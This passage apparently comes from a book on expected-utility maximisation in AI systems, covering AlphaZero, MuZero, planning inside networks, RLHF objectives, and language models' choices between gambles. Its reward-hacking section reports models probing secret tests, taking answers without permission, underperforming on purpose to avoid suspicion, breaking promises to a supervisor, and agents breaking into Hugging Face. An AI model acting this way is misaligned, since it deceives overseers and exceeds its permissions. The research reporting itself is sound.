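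### The most visited move

In matches, when the simulations run out, AlphaZero plays the move that the most simulations followed, which may not be the move with the highest average value. The two differ in this invented example, with 800 simulations and values from 0 to 1.

| Move | First-guess probability | Average value | Simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.50 | 598 |
| B | 0.15 | 0.52 | 190 |
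| C | 0.05 | 0.40 | 12 |

The program plays A, although B has the highest estimated value. The search could end this way because the formula gives A and B scores of 0.549 and C a score of 0.540. With scores this close, the search would keep dividing its simulations in roughly the same proportions. A receives three times as many simulations as B because the network's first guess favoured it so strongly.

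Counting simulations has an advantage over comparing averages, because a high average over five simulations may be a fluke, while a move gets hundreds of simulations only if its average holds up. Still, B's average comes from 190 simulations, and the program gives up 0.02 in estimated value by playing A.

*Learning and Planning in Complex Action Spaces* (2021) explains the pattern with a result by Grill and colleagues. The shares of simulations approximately maximise

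average value − λ × distance from the first guess

where the distance is a standard measure of how far two probability distributions differ, and λ depends on the number of simulations. The longer the search, the smaller λ becomes. If the averages in the table stayed the same, B would overtake A after about 13,000 simulations. Expected utility does not predict this switch, because no probability or utility has changed.

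In training, the program picks moves at random in proportion to the number of simulations each received, so it would play A 75% of the time, B 24% and C 1.5%. This gives up some value in order to try more moves.

Another problem is that AlphaZero is not guaranteed to improve on the network's first guess when it runs only a few simulations, according to *Evaluating Game Difficulty in Tetris Block Puzzle* (2026). A variant called Gumbel AlphaZero has this guarantee. It draws a few candidate moves at random, favouring those the network rates highly, then repeatedly divides simulations among them and drops the weaker ones until one is left. *MiniZero* (2023) notes that this move is also the most visited. Researchers are still looking for better rules, and *Towards Optimal Policy Improvement* (2026) compares the playing strength of different rules in chess and 9×9 Go at a range of search budgets.

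### How the scoring shapes play

According to Silver and colleagues, AlphaGo Zero, an earlier DeepMind program that played only Go, maximised its probability of winning. This objective ignores the margin of victory, although Go players count points at the end of the game. Suppose one move gives a 90% chance of winning by 20 points, another gives a 95% chance of winning by half a point, and any loss would be by half a point. AlphaGo Zero should choose the second move. A program trained to maximise its average margin would choose the first, which averages 17.95 points, compared with 0.45 for the second. The AlphaGo programs are indifferent to the size of a win because of the utilities their designers chose, and this indifference is not a sign of weak play.

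Chess also has draws, so AlphaZero needs a value for them. Suppose it can either force a draw or take a gamble that wins with probability p and otherwise loses. If a win is worth +1, a draw 0 and a loss −1, the gamble is worth 2p − 1 on average, so it is better than the draw when p is above 1/2. In a tournament that awards three points for a win, one for a draw and none for a loss, the gamble is worth 3p points on average, so it is better when p is above 1/3. A program trained on the first scoring would be too cautious in that tournament. At p = 0.4, it would take the draw for one point, although the gamble is worth 1.2 points on average.

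The researchers also had AlphaZero resign a match game if its estimated chance of winning fell to 5%, a rule that didn't come from the scoring. A strict maximiser of the expected result would play on, because losing later is no worse than losing immediately.

### MuZero and video compression

AlphaZero uses the rules of the game to work out where each move leads, whereas MuZero learns a model to use instead. Its network takes an internal summary of the situation and a proposed action, and predicts the next summary, the immediate reward, the value and an initial estimate of the following action. Tree search then runs on these predictions. Schrittwieser and colleagues found that MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess, shogi and Go, and set a new record across 57 Atari video games. The model predicts a single next summary for each action, rather than several with probabilities, so any uncertainty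 has to be reflected in the values.

In *MuZero with Self-competition for Rate Control in VP9 Video Compression*, Mandhane, Zhernov and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) applied this method to video compression. Their program controls part of VP9, a compression format that YouTube uses. For each frame, it chooses one of 256 levels of compression. A lower level preserves more detail but uses more bits. The aim is the best picture quality for the whole clip within a limit on the bitrate (bits per second). Bits used on a quiet opening are not available for a busy ending, so each choice affects later ones, as moves do in a game.

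Quality here means PSNR, a measure in decibels of how closely the compressed picture matches the original. The reward compares each attempt with a running average of the program's earlier attempts at the same clip, rather than using PSNR directly. If both are within the bitrate limit, the attempt earns +1 for a better PSNR than the average and −1 for a worse one. Otherwise, it earns +1 if it has the smaller excess over the limit and −1 if it has the larger. Suppose earlier attempts averaged 40 decibels and stayed within the limit. A new attempt within the limit scores +1 at 40.1 decibels and also at 43, while one that reaches 45 by exceeding the limit scores −1. As with AlphaGo Zero, the size of the margin therefore does not affect the reward, at least until the new results change the average.

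A more conventional design would subtract a penalty for each excess bit from the quality. The researchers tried this but found the penalty hard to tune, and no single value suited every video and limit. They also tested a version of the ±1 reward that adds some credit for using fewer bits. They compared this version and the original ±1 reward with VP9's standard controller on 3,062 five-second clips.

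| | Standard controller | MuZero | MuZero with credit for fewer bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bitrate saved at equal PSNR | – | 4.72% | 6.28% |
| Bitrate saved at equal VMAF | – | 0.53% | 1.88% |
| Attempts over the limit | 64.00% | 20.34% | 16.10% |

Most of the saving disappears when quality is measured with VMAF, which is meant to reflect quality as people perceive it. The program had learned to improve PSNR instead. Chenjie Gu, one of the researchers, told Kahn (2022) for *YouTube video streaming now using A.I. that mastered chess and Go* that the same problem arose with slideshows. Viewers care about the slides, but MuZero often used more bits on the transitions between them because more was changing there. YouTube's engineers fixed this with hand-written rules.

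The tested program also did no tree search. During training, it ran 200 simulations for each frame and used estimates of expected reward to improve its choices. Compression has to be fast, so in the tests it took the level its network gave the highest probability, without comparing expected rewards. It could still act as though it had planned. In one clip, it saved bits over the first 140 frames for a scene change near the end, which it could anticipate because it receives statistics on the whole video in advance.

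DeepMind's *MuZero's first step from research into the real world* (2022) announced that the system was running on a portion of YouTube's live traffic and cutting bitrate by 4% on average. Anton Zhernov, another of the researchers, told Kahn that it was in use on most YouTube videos. Neither account makes clear whether the live version uses search. Google DeepMind's *MuZero, AlphaZero, and AlphaDev* (2023) reported that the company had extended MuZero to decisions about how to group frames and which to use as references. An undated company page, Google DeepMind's *AlphaZero and MuZero*, still describes the YouTube work in the present tense, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) relies on the 2022 announcement. It is unclear how much of YouTube's video MuZero handles today.

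### Deciding how long to search

XiXiDu asked in 2012 how anyone could calculate whether a calculation was worth doing without first calculating whether that calculation was worth doing. DeepMind's designers avoided the regress by fixing the amount of search in advance. MuZero runs 800 simulations per move in board games and 50 in Atari games. A fixed number is simple, but the program runs as many simulations for an obvious recapture as for a difficult position, and the designers still have to choose the number.

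Schrittwieser and colleagues found that in Go, MuZero benefited from searches up to a hundred times longer than those used in training. In Atari games, the benefit levelled off at around 100 simulations, and MuZero played well even with one. Using one simulation amounts to following the network's first choice of move without comparing the values of alternatives, so this result shows that the trained program barely needs that comparison in Atari.

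Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald proposed a more flexible answer in 1991, which is to estimate the value of further computation. *Learning to select computations* (2017) presents this value as the expected improvement in the decision minus the cost of computing. The program stops when no computation has a positive value.

Suppose move A is known to be worth 0.50, and the current estimate for B is 0.48. One more computation will show that B is really worth either 0.58 or 0.38, with equal probability. Without it, the program plays A and gets 0.50. With it, the program plays B in the good case and A in the bad case, for an average of

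0.5 × 0.58 + 0.5 × 0.50 = 0.54

The computation is worth doing if the resources it uses are worth less than 0.04. If it could only show that B is worth 0.49 or 0.47, it would have no value, because the program would play A either way. *Search as Computation Allocation* (2026) works out when more information leads to a better decision.

This idea also casts doubt on the usual rules for choosing which line to simulate. UCT, an influential rule for tree search, comes from research on gambling machines, where every pull of a bad machine costs money. Simulating a bad move, however, takes no more computation than simulating a good one, and only the final choice counts. *Selecting Computations* (2014) therefore treats simulation as a selection problem, where the aim is to find the best option. Two groups of researchers have changed UCT to choose the first move of each simulation by the value of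 the information it would give. Both reported significant improvements, according to *Static and Dynamic Values of Computation in MCTS* (2020).

Calculating the value of computation exactly is usually infeasible, because the program would have to consider every sequence of further computations and every possible result. A common shortcut considers one computation at a time, but this can stop the search too early. Suppose each computation moves the estimate for B up or down by 0.015, with equal probability. One computation can raise it from 0.48 only to 0.495, which is still below A's 0.50, so it appears worthless. Two computations have a one in four chance of raising it to 0.51, which makes the pair worth 0.0025 before subtracting the value of the time they take. Checking pairs as well would catch this case but miss others that need three computations. The designer eventually has to decide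 how far the program should look, which ends the regress by hand, one level higher than a fixed budget does. The designer also has to express the value of computing time in the same units as the result of the game.

### Looking ahead inside a chess network

A network used without search receives the position once and outputs a move. Nobody programmed it to consider future moves, so to find out whether it does, researchers have to examine its internal numbers, called activations.

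Researchers have two main tools. A probe is a small, separate model that they train to read some fact from the network's activations. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain the information, although the network may not use it. In an intervention, researchers change some activations and see whether the output changes. This can show that the network uses the information.

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network from Leela Chess Zero, a program that normally combines its network with tree search, as AlphaZero does. Without the search, the network has a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess. It was trained to predict the results of tree searches by an earlier version.

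The researchers started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning first move. They removed puzzles that a weaker network could solve, since simple pattern recognition might be enough for those, and puzzles that Leela got wrong, which left 22,500. The solutions run for at least three moves, counting the opponent's reply as the second.

For each puzzle, the researchers made a small change to the board that altered Leela's preferred move but hardly affected the weaker network. They ran Leela on both boards and copied the activations for one square, at one layer, from the altered run into the original run. Doing this at the tenth of the network's 15 layers, for the square where the third move would land, reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to cut a probability of 50% to 13%. The most influential other square in each puzzle, excluding the altered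 square and the square where the first move lands, had an average effect of 0.55, enough to cut 50% to about 37%.

They also found a component that often carries information from the third move's square to the first move's. Cutting this one link reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, a much larger effect than cutting the component's other 4,095 links together. In a separate test on puzzles with solutions longer than three moves, they stopped the network from computing what the piece could do after the third move. This reduced the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of those puzzles.

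A probe identified the third move's landing square with 92% accuracy. The same kind of probe was only 15% accurate on a copy of the network with random weights, so the probe could not have been solving the puzzles itself.

Together, these results are good evidence that Leela looks ahead in difficult tactical positions. They are weaker evidence about its ordinary play, because the researchers selected puzzles that call for look-ahead. In 83% of the puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece. The effects were weaker in the rest. The researchers followed only one line of play in each puzzle and did not test whether Leela compares several.

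Cruz (2025) took up that question in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, and found evidence that the network considers more than one line and processes information about positions up to seven moves ahead. How far it looks depends heavily on the position. Look-ahead may also fail to determine the move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats Jenner and colleagues' tests on what it calls "forgotten puzzles", to find out whether look-ahead breaks down there or works but is overridden. It concludes that the network's learned priors override look-ahead.

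### Plans in a Sokoban network

In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto targets in a maze. Boxes can't be pulled, so one careless push may make the puzzle unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a network that learned the game by trial and error. The network has no tree search and no separate model of how the maze works, but it processes each position three times before it moves.

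Earlier studies had suggested that such networks plan. Bush and colleagues cite Taufeeque and colleagues (2024), who found that the networks perform better with extra computing time, and another study in which the networks outperformed MuZero at Sokoban. Planning could explain the benefit of extra time, but so could other mechanisms, so Bush and colleagues examined the networks' internal workings.

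The researchers trained probes to predict, for every square in the maze, the direction from which the player would next step onto it and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. Either answer could also be "never". The probes were trained on 3,000 games and tested on 1,000 others. They did far better than probes given only the maze, so the network had computed a good deal about its own future moves. Each of the simpler probes had only 160 parameters and read the activations for a single square, so it had little capacity to solve the puzzle itself.

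When the probes' outputs are drawn as arrows on the maze, they usually form connected paths from boxes to targets. As the network processed a position, these paths grew forward from boxes and backward from targets, several at once. In one example, the network started on a short route that turned out to be blocked and replaced it with a longer one. By altering the activations that represent the plan, the researchers could steer the network into forming and carrying out a different one. During training, the plans appeared at about the same time as the network's ability to benefit from extra computing time.

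### Why a plan is not an expected utility

Bush and colleagues count a system as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and the plans then influence its actions. A system can do this without using probabilities or graded utilities. Sokoban has no chance events, so the result of every plan is certain. A program that looks for any route that works could push the same boxes in the same order as one that multiplies each route's probability of success by its utility. Jenner and colleagues' puzzles have a similar limitation, because each has one winning first move, which a program that searches for a forced win will find without weighing a probable win against a safe draw.

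Leela's network outputs probabilities of a win, a draw and a loss alongside its suggested move. An engineer could multiply these probabilities by any utilities. But both outputs come from shared layers, and the experiments did not test whether the suggested move depends on the probabilities.

A version of Sokoban that involves chance would be a better test. Suppose a short route earns 10 points but has a probability q of leaving a box stuck, which earns nothing, while a long route always earns 8. The short route is worth 10(1 − q), so a maximiser switches to the long one when q rises above 0.2. Researchers could use probes to look for activations that represent q and the points for each route, and then change them one at a time. Raising the represented q from 0.1 to 0.3 should make the network take the long route. Lowering the represented reward for the long route from 8 to 6 should then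 make it switch back to the short one, because the switch point is now 0.4. A network that had only learned to avoid risks above 20% would respond only to the first change.

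## Language models trained to maximise expected reward

The Sokoban network learned by trial and error from the start, but a language model first goes through two other stages of training, described in *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book on the later stages. In pretraining, a network reads a very large amount of text and learns to predict the next token. The resulting base model continues a text instead of answering it, so it may follow a question with more questions. Supervised fine-tuning then trains the model to imitate good responses to instructions. In both stages the model learns to reproduce text it is given, and nothing scores the consequences of its answers.

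Reinforcement learning introduces scores into training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and developers usually train a second network, the reward model, to predict which answer people would prefer. The reward model can then score new answers without anyone reading them. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a published recipe for training a language model, uses this method for open-ended answers, which no program can check. It uses an existing reward model and adds a penalty for overly long answers. It leaves out prompts with complicated instructions because the reward model's scores did not reliably reflect whether an answer had followed them.

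For mathematics and programming, a program can score the model's output by comparing the answer with the known one or running tests on the code. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) uses such checkable rewards to train the Mellum 2 model because errors in a learned reward model could have drowned out the training signal. The survey *Graph Engineering in the Era of LLM Agents* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning has shifted from human preferences towards checkable rewards, and now also trains models to search and use other tools.

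Mellum 2's developers used a variation of GRPO, which has the model attempt each problem several times and compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. Suppose two of eight attempts are right and earn 1, and the rest earn 0. The average is 0.25, so the algorithm makes the right attempts more likely and the wrong ones less likely. Over many problems, this raises the expected reward, which is the average reward across the prompts and the answers the model might give.

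### Expected reward, minus a penalty for drifting

A reward model is most reliable on answers like those it learned from, so developers often penalise the model for moving far from a reference model, usually the version they had before reinforcement learning. For a given prompt, let π(y) be the probability that the model gives answer y, π_ref(y) the reference model's probability, and r(y) the reward. Training then tries to maximise

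J = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log[π(y) / π_ref(y)]

The first sum is the expected reward. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if the two models give the same probabilities and grows as their probabilities differ more. The coefficient β sets how heavily the objective penalises this divergence.

*Learning When to Think* (2026) derives the best possible policy with calculus. At the optimum, moving a little probability from one answer to another cannot help, so r(y) − β log[π(y) / π_ref(y)] must be the same for every answer. Solving for π(y) gives

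π*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) proves that no other policy does as well. It also points out that the formula is the Boltzmann distribution of statistical physics, and that researchers on language models largely rediscovered it for themselves.

Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, a worse one with reward 0 and a better one with reward 1. The reference model gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and β is 0.5. The worse answer gets a weight of 0.9 × exp(0/0.5) = 0.9, and the better one gets 0.1 × exp(1/0.5) ≈ 0.739. Dividing by the sum of the weights, 1.639, gives the better answer a probability of about 0.45, so a perfectly trained model would still give the worse answer about 55% of the time.

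| Policy | Chance of better answer | Expected reward | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Optimum | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Always the better answer | 1 | 1 | 1.15 | −0.15 |

Under this objective, always giving the better answer scores lower than not training. The better answer is the more likely one only when β is below about 0.46. Its probability is 0.86 at β = 0.25 and 0.9996 at β = 0.1. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026) proves in general that the best achievable total approaches the highest expected reward as β falls to zero, provided the reference model gives every option some probability.

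The optimum also depends on the scale of the rewards, whereas doubling every utility in the umbrella example left the choice unchanged. Doubling both rewards here has the same effect as halving β, so it raises the better answer's probability from 0.45 to 0.86. An expected utility maximiser with these rewards as utilities would pick the better answer every time on either scale. Counting the penalty as part of the utility would make an answer's utility depend on how likely the model was to give it. Having the software always output the likeliest answer wouldn't help either, because at β = 0.5 that would be the worse one.

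### The trainer's maximum and the model's choice

The formula describes the result of perfect training, not how the trained model produces an answer. In ordinary use, a language model calculates probabilities for the next token, the software uses them to pick a token, and the process repeats. This process does not use a reward or the formula's β.

*Two notions of a goal*, an essay on LessWrong, distinguishes optimisation during learning from optimisation in action. People do both at once, since they learn as they act. Once a model's training has stopped, only optimisation in action can remain, and whether the model does any depends on what training produced. The same training objective could produce a model containing something that compares the likely results of different answers, as the chess and Sokoban networks contain something like plans. It could equally produce a model with a large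 stock of habits that earned reward in the past.

### Whether reward becomes the goal

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2022 that people routinely confuse the trainer's objective with the model's. His essay *Reward is not the optimization target* defines a "reward optimizer" as an agent that would reliably choose to get reward without completing its task rather than complete the task without reward. Turner thinks reinforcement learning will not usually produce such an agent.

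He imagines a person training a robot by pressing a button whenever the robot puts trash in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations that led to this, such as recognising trash and picking it up. It doesn't strengthen thoughts about the button unless they also played a part. A clever robot might later work out that it could press the button itself. But by then it would be aiming for tidy rooms, and pressing the button would train it to press buttons instead, so it would have a reason to leave the button alone.

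Turner argues that selecting for reward selects equally for anything that always accompanies it, so training need not produce an agent that pursues reward, even though such an agent should get a lot of it. If an agent earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object, training favours reaching red objects just as strongly. Similarly, evolution selected for genetic fitness but did not produce people who care mainly about it. The argument applies to algorithms that adjust a policy directly, without planning from a model of the world. Turner accepts that AIXI would pursue reward, because Hutter defined it that way.

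The writer Gwern disagreed, saying that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. The LessWrong question *When is reward ever the optimization target* describes the dispute and asks for proofs or experiments that would settle it.

The case against Turner is stronger for language models than for his robot. Their pretraining text includes discussions of reinforcement learning, so they can reason about reward before the first reward arrives, and training can then strengthen that reasoning. Turner has since conceded this. Developers also train language models on a very wide variety of tasks. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, argue that working out what the grader (the process that scores the answers) will accept helps with nearly all of those tasks, while a habit such as putting trash away helps with only a few.

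Whether training favours models that exploit flaws in their graders depends largely on how good the graders are. Suppose a model can solve 60% of its problems honestly, and one grader in twenty has a flaw that lets a wrong solution pass. A model that only tries to solve the problems has an expected reward of 0.6. One that also exploits the flaws has an expected reward of 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.62, so training will favour it. With perfect graders, both models would have the same expected reward, so training would not favour either and could not remove an existing tendency to pursue the grader's approval.

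### A coin at the end of the level

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to play CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. The only reward is 10 points for reaching the coin. The agent trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels, always with the coin at the far right, next to a wall. They then tested it on levels with the coin in a random place, which separated the reward from the location that had always accompanied it.

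The agent still avoided the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. In training, getting the coin and going right had earned the same reward. When the researchers put the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels, the agent became much better at going for it. Rohin Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and found that varying the coin's position within the last fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere.

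The original agent collected more coins than an agent that could not see them would have collected by accident, but this may not mean much. In another replication, *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent was only 3.63% above the comparison level, and even that difference may have come from its skill at staying alive.

The training method used two outputs, an actor that chose the moves and a critic that estimated future reward. If the actor had been choosing whatever the critic rated highest, the agent would have been following its own estimates of expected reward, even if they were wrong. Langosco and colleagues checked this with levels where the agent could pass through the final wall. The reward was for the coin, but the critic gave its highest values just before the wall, and having a coin in view made no noticeable difference to those values. An agent guided by the critic would have stopped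 at the wall or come back to it, but this agent went through and kept going right all 114 times it got there.

In a second game, the agent earned reward by opening chests, and keys were useful only because opening a chest used one up. It trained on mazes with twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting. In test mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although the extra keys earned it nothing and collecting them delayed the reward.

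Langosco and colleagues suggest a way to tell whether behaviour such as "go right" reflects a goal or a habit. They compare two explanations of an agent's path, one in which the agent is heading for a particular place and one in which it follows a fixed rule about whatever is in front of it. They tested this on artificial paths through a small grid. Paths that led reliably to the wrong square got a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed, and paths that followed one memorised route and otherwise wandered got 0.07. The comparison avoids the problem that any behaviour maximises some utility, because it allows only a short list of possible goals. But the researchers say the method quickly becomes impractical in larger environments, and nobody has a comparable list of goals for a language model.

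### Reward hacking

The CoinRun agent scored badly once the coin moved. Language models more often fail by reward hacking, which means scoring well without doing what the designers wanted. For example, a model might write code that recognises the tests instead of code that solves the problem.

*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested models on small grid puzzles in which the model sees one reward and the researchers also track a hidden safety objective. Leading models earned high visible reward but did poorly on the hidden objective, even with no training on the puzzles, and reinforcement learning did not fix this. A model told to get a high score might do the same just by following instructions, so these results don't show that reward is the model's own goal.

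Højmark and colleagues collect more direct evidence that models take the grader into account. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to learn about a task's secret tests. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview obtained the correct answers without permission, then submitted a deliberately imperfect solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". In Claude Fable 5, Anthropic found internal activity that represented the grader. Suppressing it changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training, so the representation was helping the model earn reward.

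Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research tested for such behaviour systematically by changing a model's beliefs about its grader. They trained two copies of the model on thousands of invented memos, articles and papers. In the first copy's documents, the grader preferred a compact way of building lists in Python, while users preferred ordinary loops. The second copy's documents reversed these preferences. If the first copy uses the compact form much more often than the second, the model is following the grader against the users. The researchers didn't put the preferences in the prompt, because a capable model might have recognised a test and behaved accordingly.

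They first tried the method on three models they had trained to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership respectively. It identified the right one in nearly every comparison, but on three of the four sets of tasks the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader.

They then applied it to four versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points of a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the model's preference for the grader over other authorities grew during training, while its preferences among the other authorities changed much less. In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed to finish the job. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

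| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the job finished |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The second column comes close to Turner's definition, since the late version usually left the job unfinished when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. The researchers also tested two models that Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had trained on coding tasks until they cheated by altering the tests. On the list-building question, the shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5.

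This experiment is the best evidence so far against a general claim that reinforcement learning leaves models indifferent to reward. However, it comes from one training run of one model, mostly on short programming tasks, and the documents may have changed more than the beliefs they were meant to change. The test also can't distinguish a model that follows the grader because it values approval for its own sake from one that seeks approval to avoid being retrained. Nor does it test Turner's prediction that models will rarely interfere with the reward signal itself, because the model had no chance to do so.

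The experiment also does not show that the models weigh expected rewards. It reversed which behaviour the grader favoured, but it did not vary the size of the reward or the chance of receiving it. A model that followed a rule of doing whatever the grader favours would also pass. To tell whether a model is weighing expected rewards or following such a rule, researchers would have to vary the reward for honesty and the chance that the supervisor notices a broken promise, as in the version of Sokoban that involves chance.

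Outside such experiments, motives are harder to establish. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, seemed mainly to be trying to learn how their test's scorer worked. That fits an agent pursuing a high score, but understanding the scorer would also help an agent with another aim that depended on passing the test. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists whether such behaviour can be traced to particular training runs among the questions for future inquiries.

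### How hard models try

A model can also fall short of maximising a goal that it has plainly understood. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measured how fully models use their abilities towards a goal stated in the prompt. Their score is

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of abilities − random result)

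where each result is an average. In one task, a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two of three to five blocks. It can measure the blocks as often as it likes, but each measurement has a typical error of 10%. Suppose random towers average 15 cm, the model's towers average 16.2 cm, and it could have averaged 17 cm with the care it is capable of. Its score is 1.2/2, or 0.6. A clumsy model that does its best scores 1.

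The researchers tested what a model was capable of by asking it to do each part of the task separately. For the tower, they had it estimate the height of a single block, recorded its errors, and simulated 10,000 choices of blocks with errors of that size. They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, all now several generations old.

Most models did not fully use their abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model took fewer measurements per block when it had a tower to build than when measuring was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once and wrote that it should probably measure them again, but did not. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped a little, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made it do worse. The models' ranking was roughly the same across tasks, which suggests that the score measures something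 fairly stable about each model.

The score covers only the goal in the prompt. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that good performance is becoming weaker evidence about a model's real objectives, because a system with other objectives may find it useful to behave well. Poor performance can also mislead, since developers may have trained their models to keep answers short, as Everitt and colleagues note. Suppose five more measurements would add 0.3 cm to the average tower, but the model treats each one as equivalent to losing 0.1 cm. Stopping early is then the maximising choice. Such a penalty could be used to explain any amount of low effort, so an observer would again have to estimate it on one task and test it on another.

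## Language models choosing between gambles and between diagnoses

The researchers who tested o3 did not vary the size or probability of its reward, but both are easy to vary in a gamble described in words. In 2026 several groups used gambles, investment portfolios and medical cases to test how closely language models' choices follow expected utility.

### Three pairs of gambles

In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) gave the same choices from three pairs of gambles to 20 language models and to 360 people in the United States.

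| Pair | Option A | Option B | Expected payoff of A | Expected payoff of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% chance of $100 | 34% chance of $96 | $33.00 | $32.64 |
| 2 | 80% chance of $5,000 | $3,500 for certain | $4,000 | $3,500 |
| 3 | 10% chance of $7 | 20% chance of $4 | $0.70 | $0.80 |

Each pair had a second version with losses in place of gains, so that option A of the second pair became an 80% chance of losing $5,000. The researchers also swapped the order of the options, and asked for the choice alone, with a one-sentence explanation, or with a short mathematical one. In most questions, they left out the odds and instead showed 20 or 100 past payoffs from each option. Each model answered each of the 324 questions ten times.

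Ge and colleagues compared the answers with those of a hypothetical chooser who always takes the higher expected payoff. Reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, matched this chooser closely, with correlations between 0.86 and 1 for GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For conversational models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, which answer directly, the correlation was below 0.5. For people it was only 0.14, probably because the researchers had picked gambles on which people tend to depart from expected payoff. The leading models did not choose much like people. Claude Haiku 4.5 came closest, with a correlation of 0.42 between its choices and theirs.

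Swapping the order of the options hardly affected the reasoning models but strongly affected the conversational ones. Asking for an explanation also strongly affected the conversational models. A one-sentence explanation brought most models closer to the payoff maximiser, but asking for mathematics often undid part of the improvement. Ge and colleagues suggest that models without mathematical training respond to such a request by writing more without reasoning any better.

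Every leading model behaved less like the payoff maximiser when given a history of payoffs instead of the odds. The change was moderate for the leading reasoning models and dramatic for the conversational ones. Some change is reasonable, because a short history can mislead even a careful chooser. If option A of the first pair had paid out 7 times in 20 and option B 8 times, their average payoffs would be $35 and $38.40, so B would be the sensible choice even though the true odds favour A. But GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 changed little when given such histories, so unrepresentative samples probably explain only a small part of the change.

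Ge and colleagues also compared open models that share a base but differ in their later training. Those trained in mathematical reasoning consistently behaved like the payoff maximiser when the prompt stated the odds. The researchers also tested copies of the Olmo 3 models from successive stages of training. After supervised fine-tuning, and before reinforcement learning began, the reasoning version already behaved much like the final model when the odds were stated. In this family, the tendency to pick the higher expected payoff therefore seems to come from imitating examples rather than from reinforcement learning, the stage that maximises expected reward. The pattern is less clear with histories, because the smaller reasoning model became far more decisive in the stage after supervised fine-tuning, when it learned from pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

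### Expected payoff is one utility function among many

Maximising expected payoff is the same as maximising expected utility when every extra dollar is worth as much as the last. Someone who values each extra dollar less than the last may choose differently. In the second pair, if the utility of nothing is 0 and the utility of $5,000 is 1, option A has an expected utility of 0.8, so a maximiser takes the certain $3,500 only if its utility is above 0.8. If every dollar counts equally, the utility of $3,500 is 0.7 and the maximiser chooses option A. If utility is proportional to the square root of the amount, it is about 0.84 and the maximiser takes the $3,500.

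No set of answers to the three questions about gains could rule out expected utility maximisation. The pairs share no prize except $0, so an observer can pick utilities for $4 and $7 that fit one answer, utilities for $96 and $100 that fit another, and utilities for $3,500 and $5,000 that fit the third. The losses are separate outcomes with their own utilities. A low correlation with the payoff maximiser is therefore not evidence that a model, or a person, is incoherent.

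The study's measure of framing has a similar weakness. It gives the top score to a chooser who switches options when gains become losses, as the payoff maximiser does in every pair. But a cautious maximiser may take both the certain gain of $3,500 and the certain loss of $3,500, because the alternative to the certain loss has a larger average loss and a worse worst case. That chooser would score zero on the pair. Ge and colleagues found that conversational models were much more sensitive to framing than reasoning models, but the score alone is not enough to tell how much of this was ordinary caution.

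Unless two options are equally good, no utilities for money can explain why a model's choice between them changes when their order is swapped or when the model is asked for a one-sentence explanation. These effects are the study's best evidence that conversational models do not maximise expected utility.

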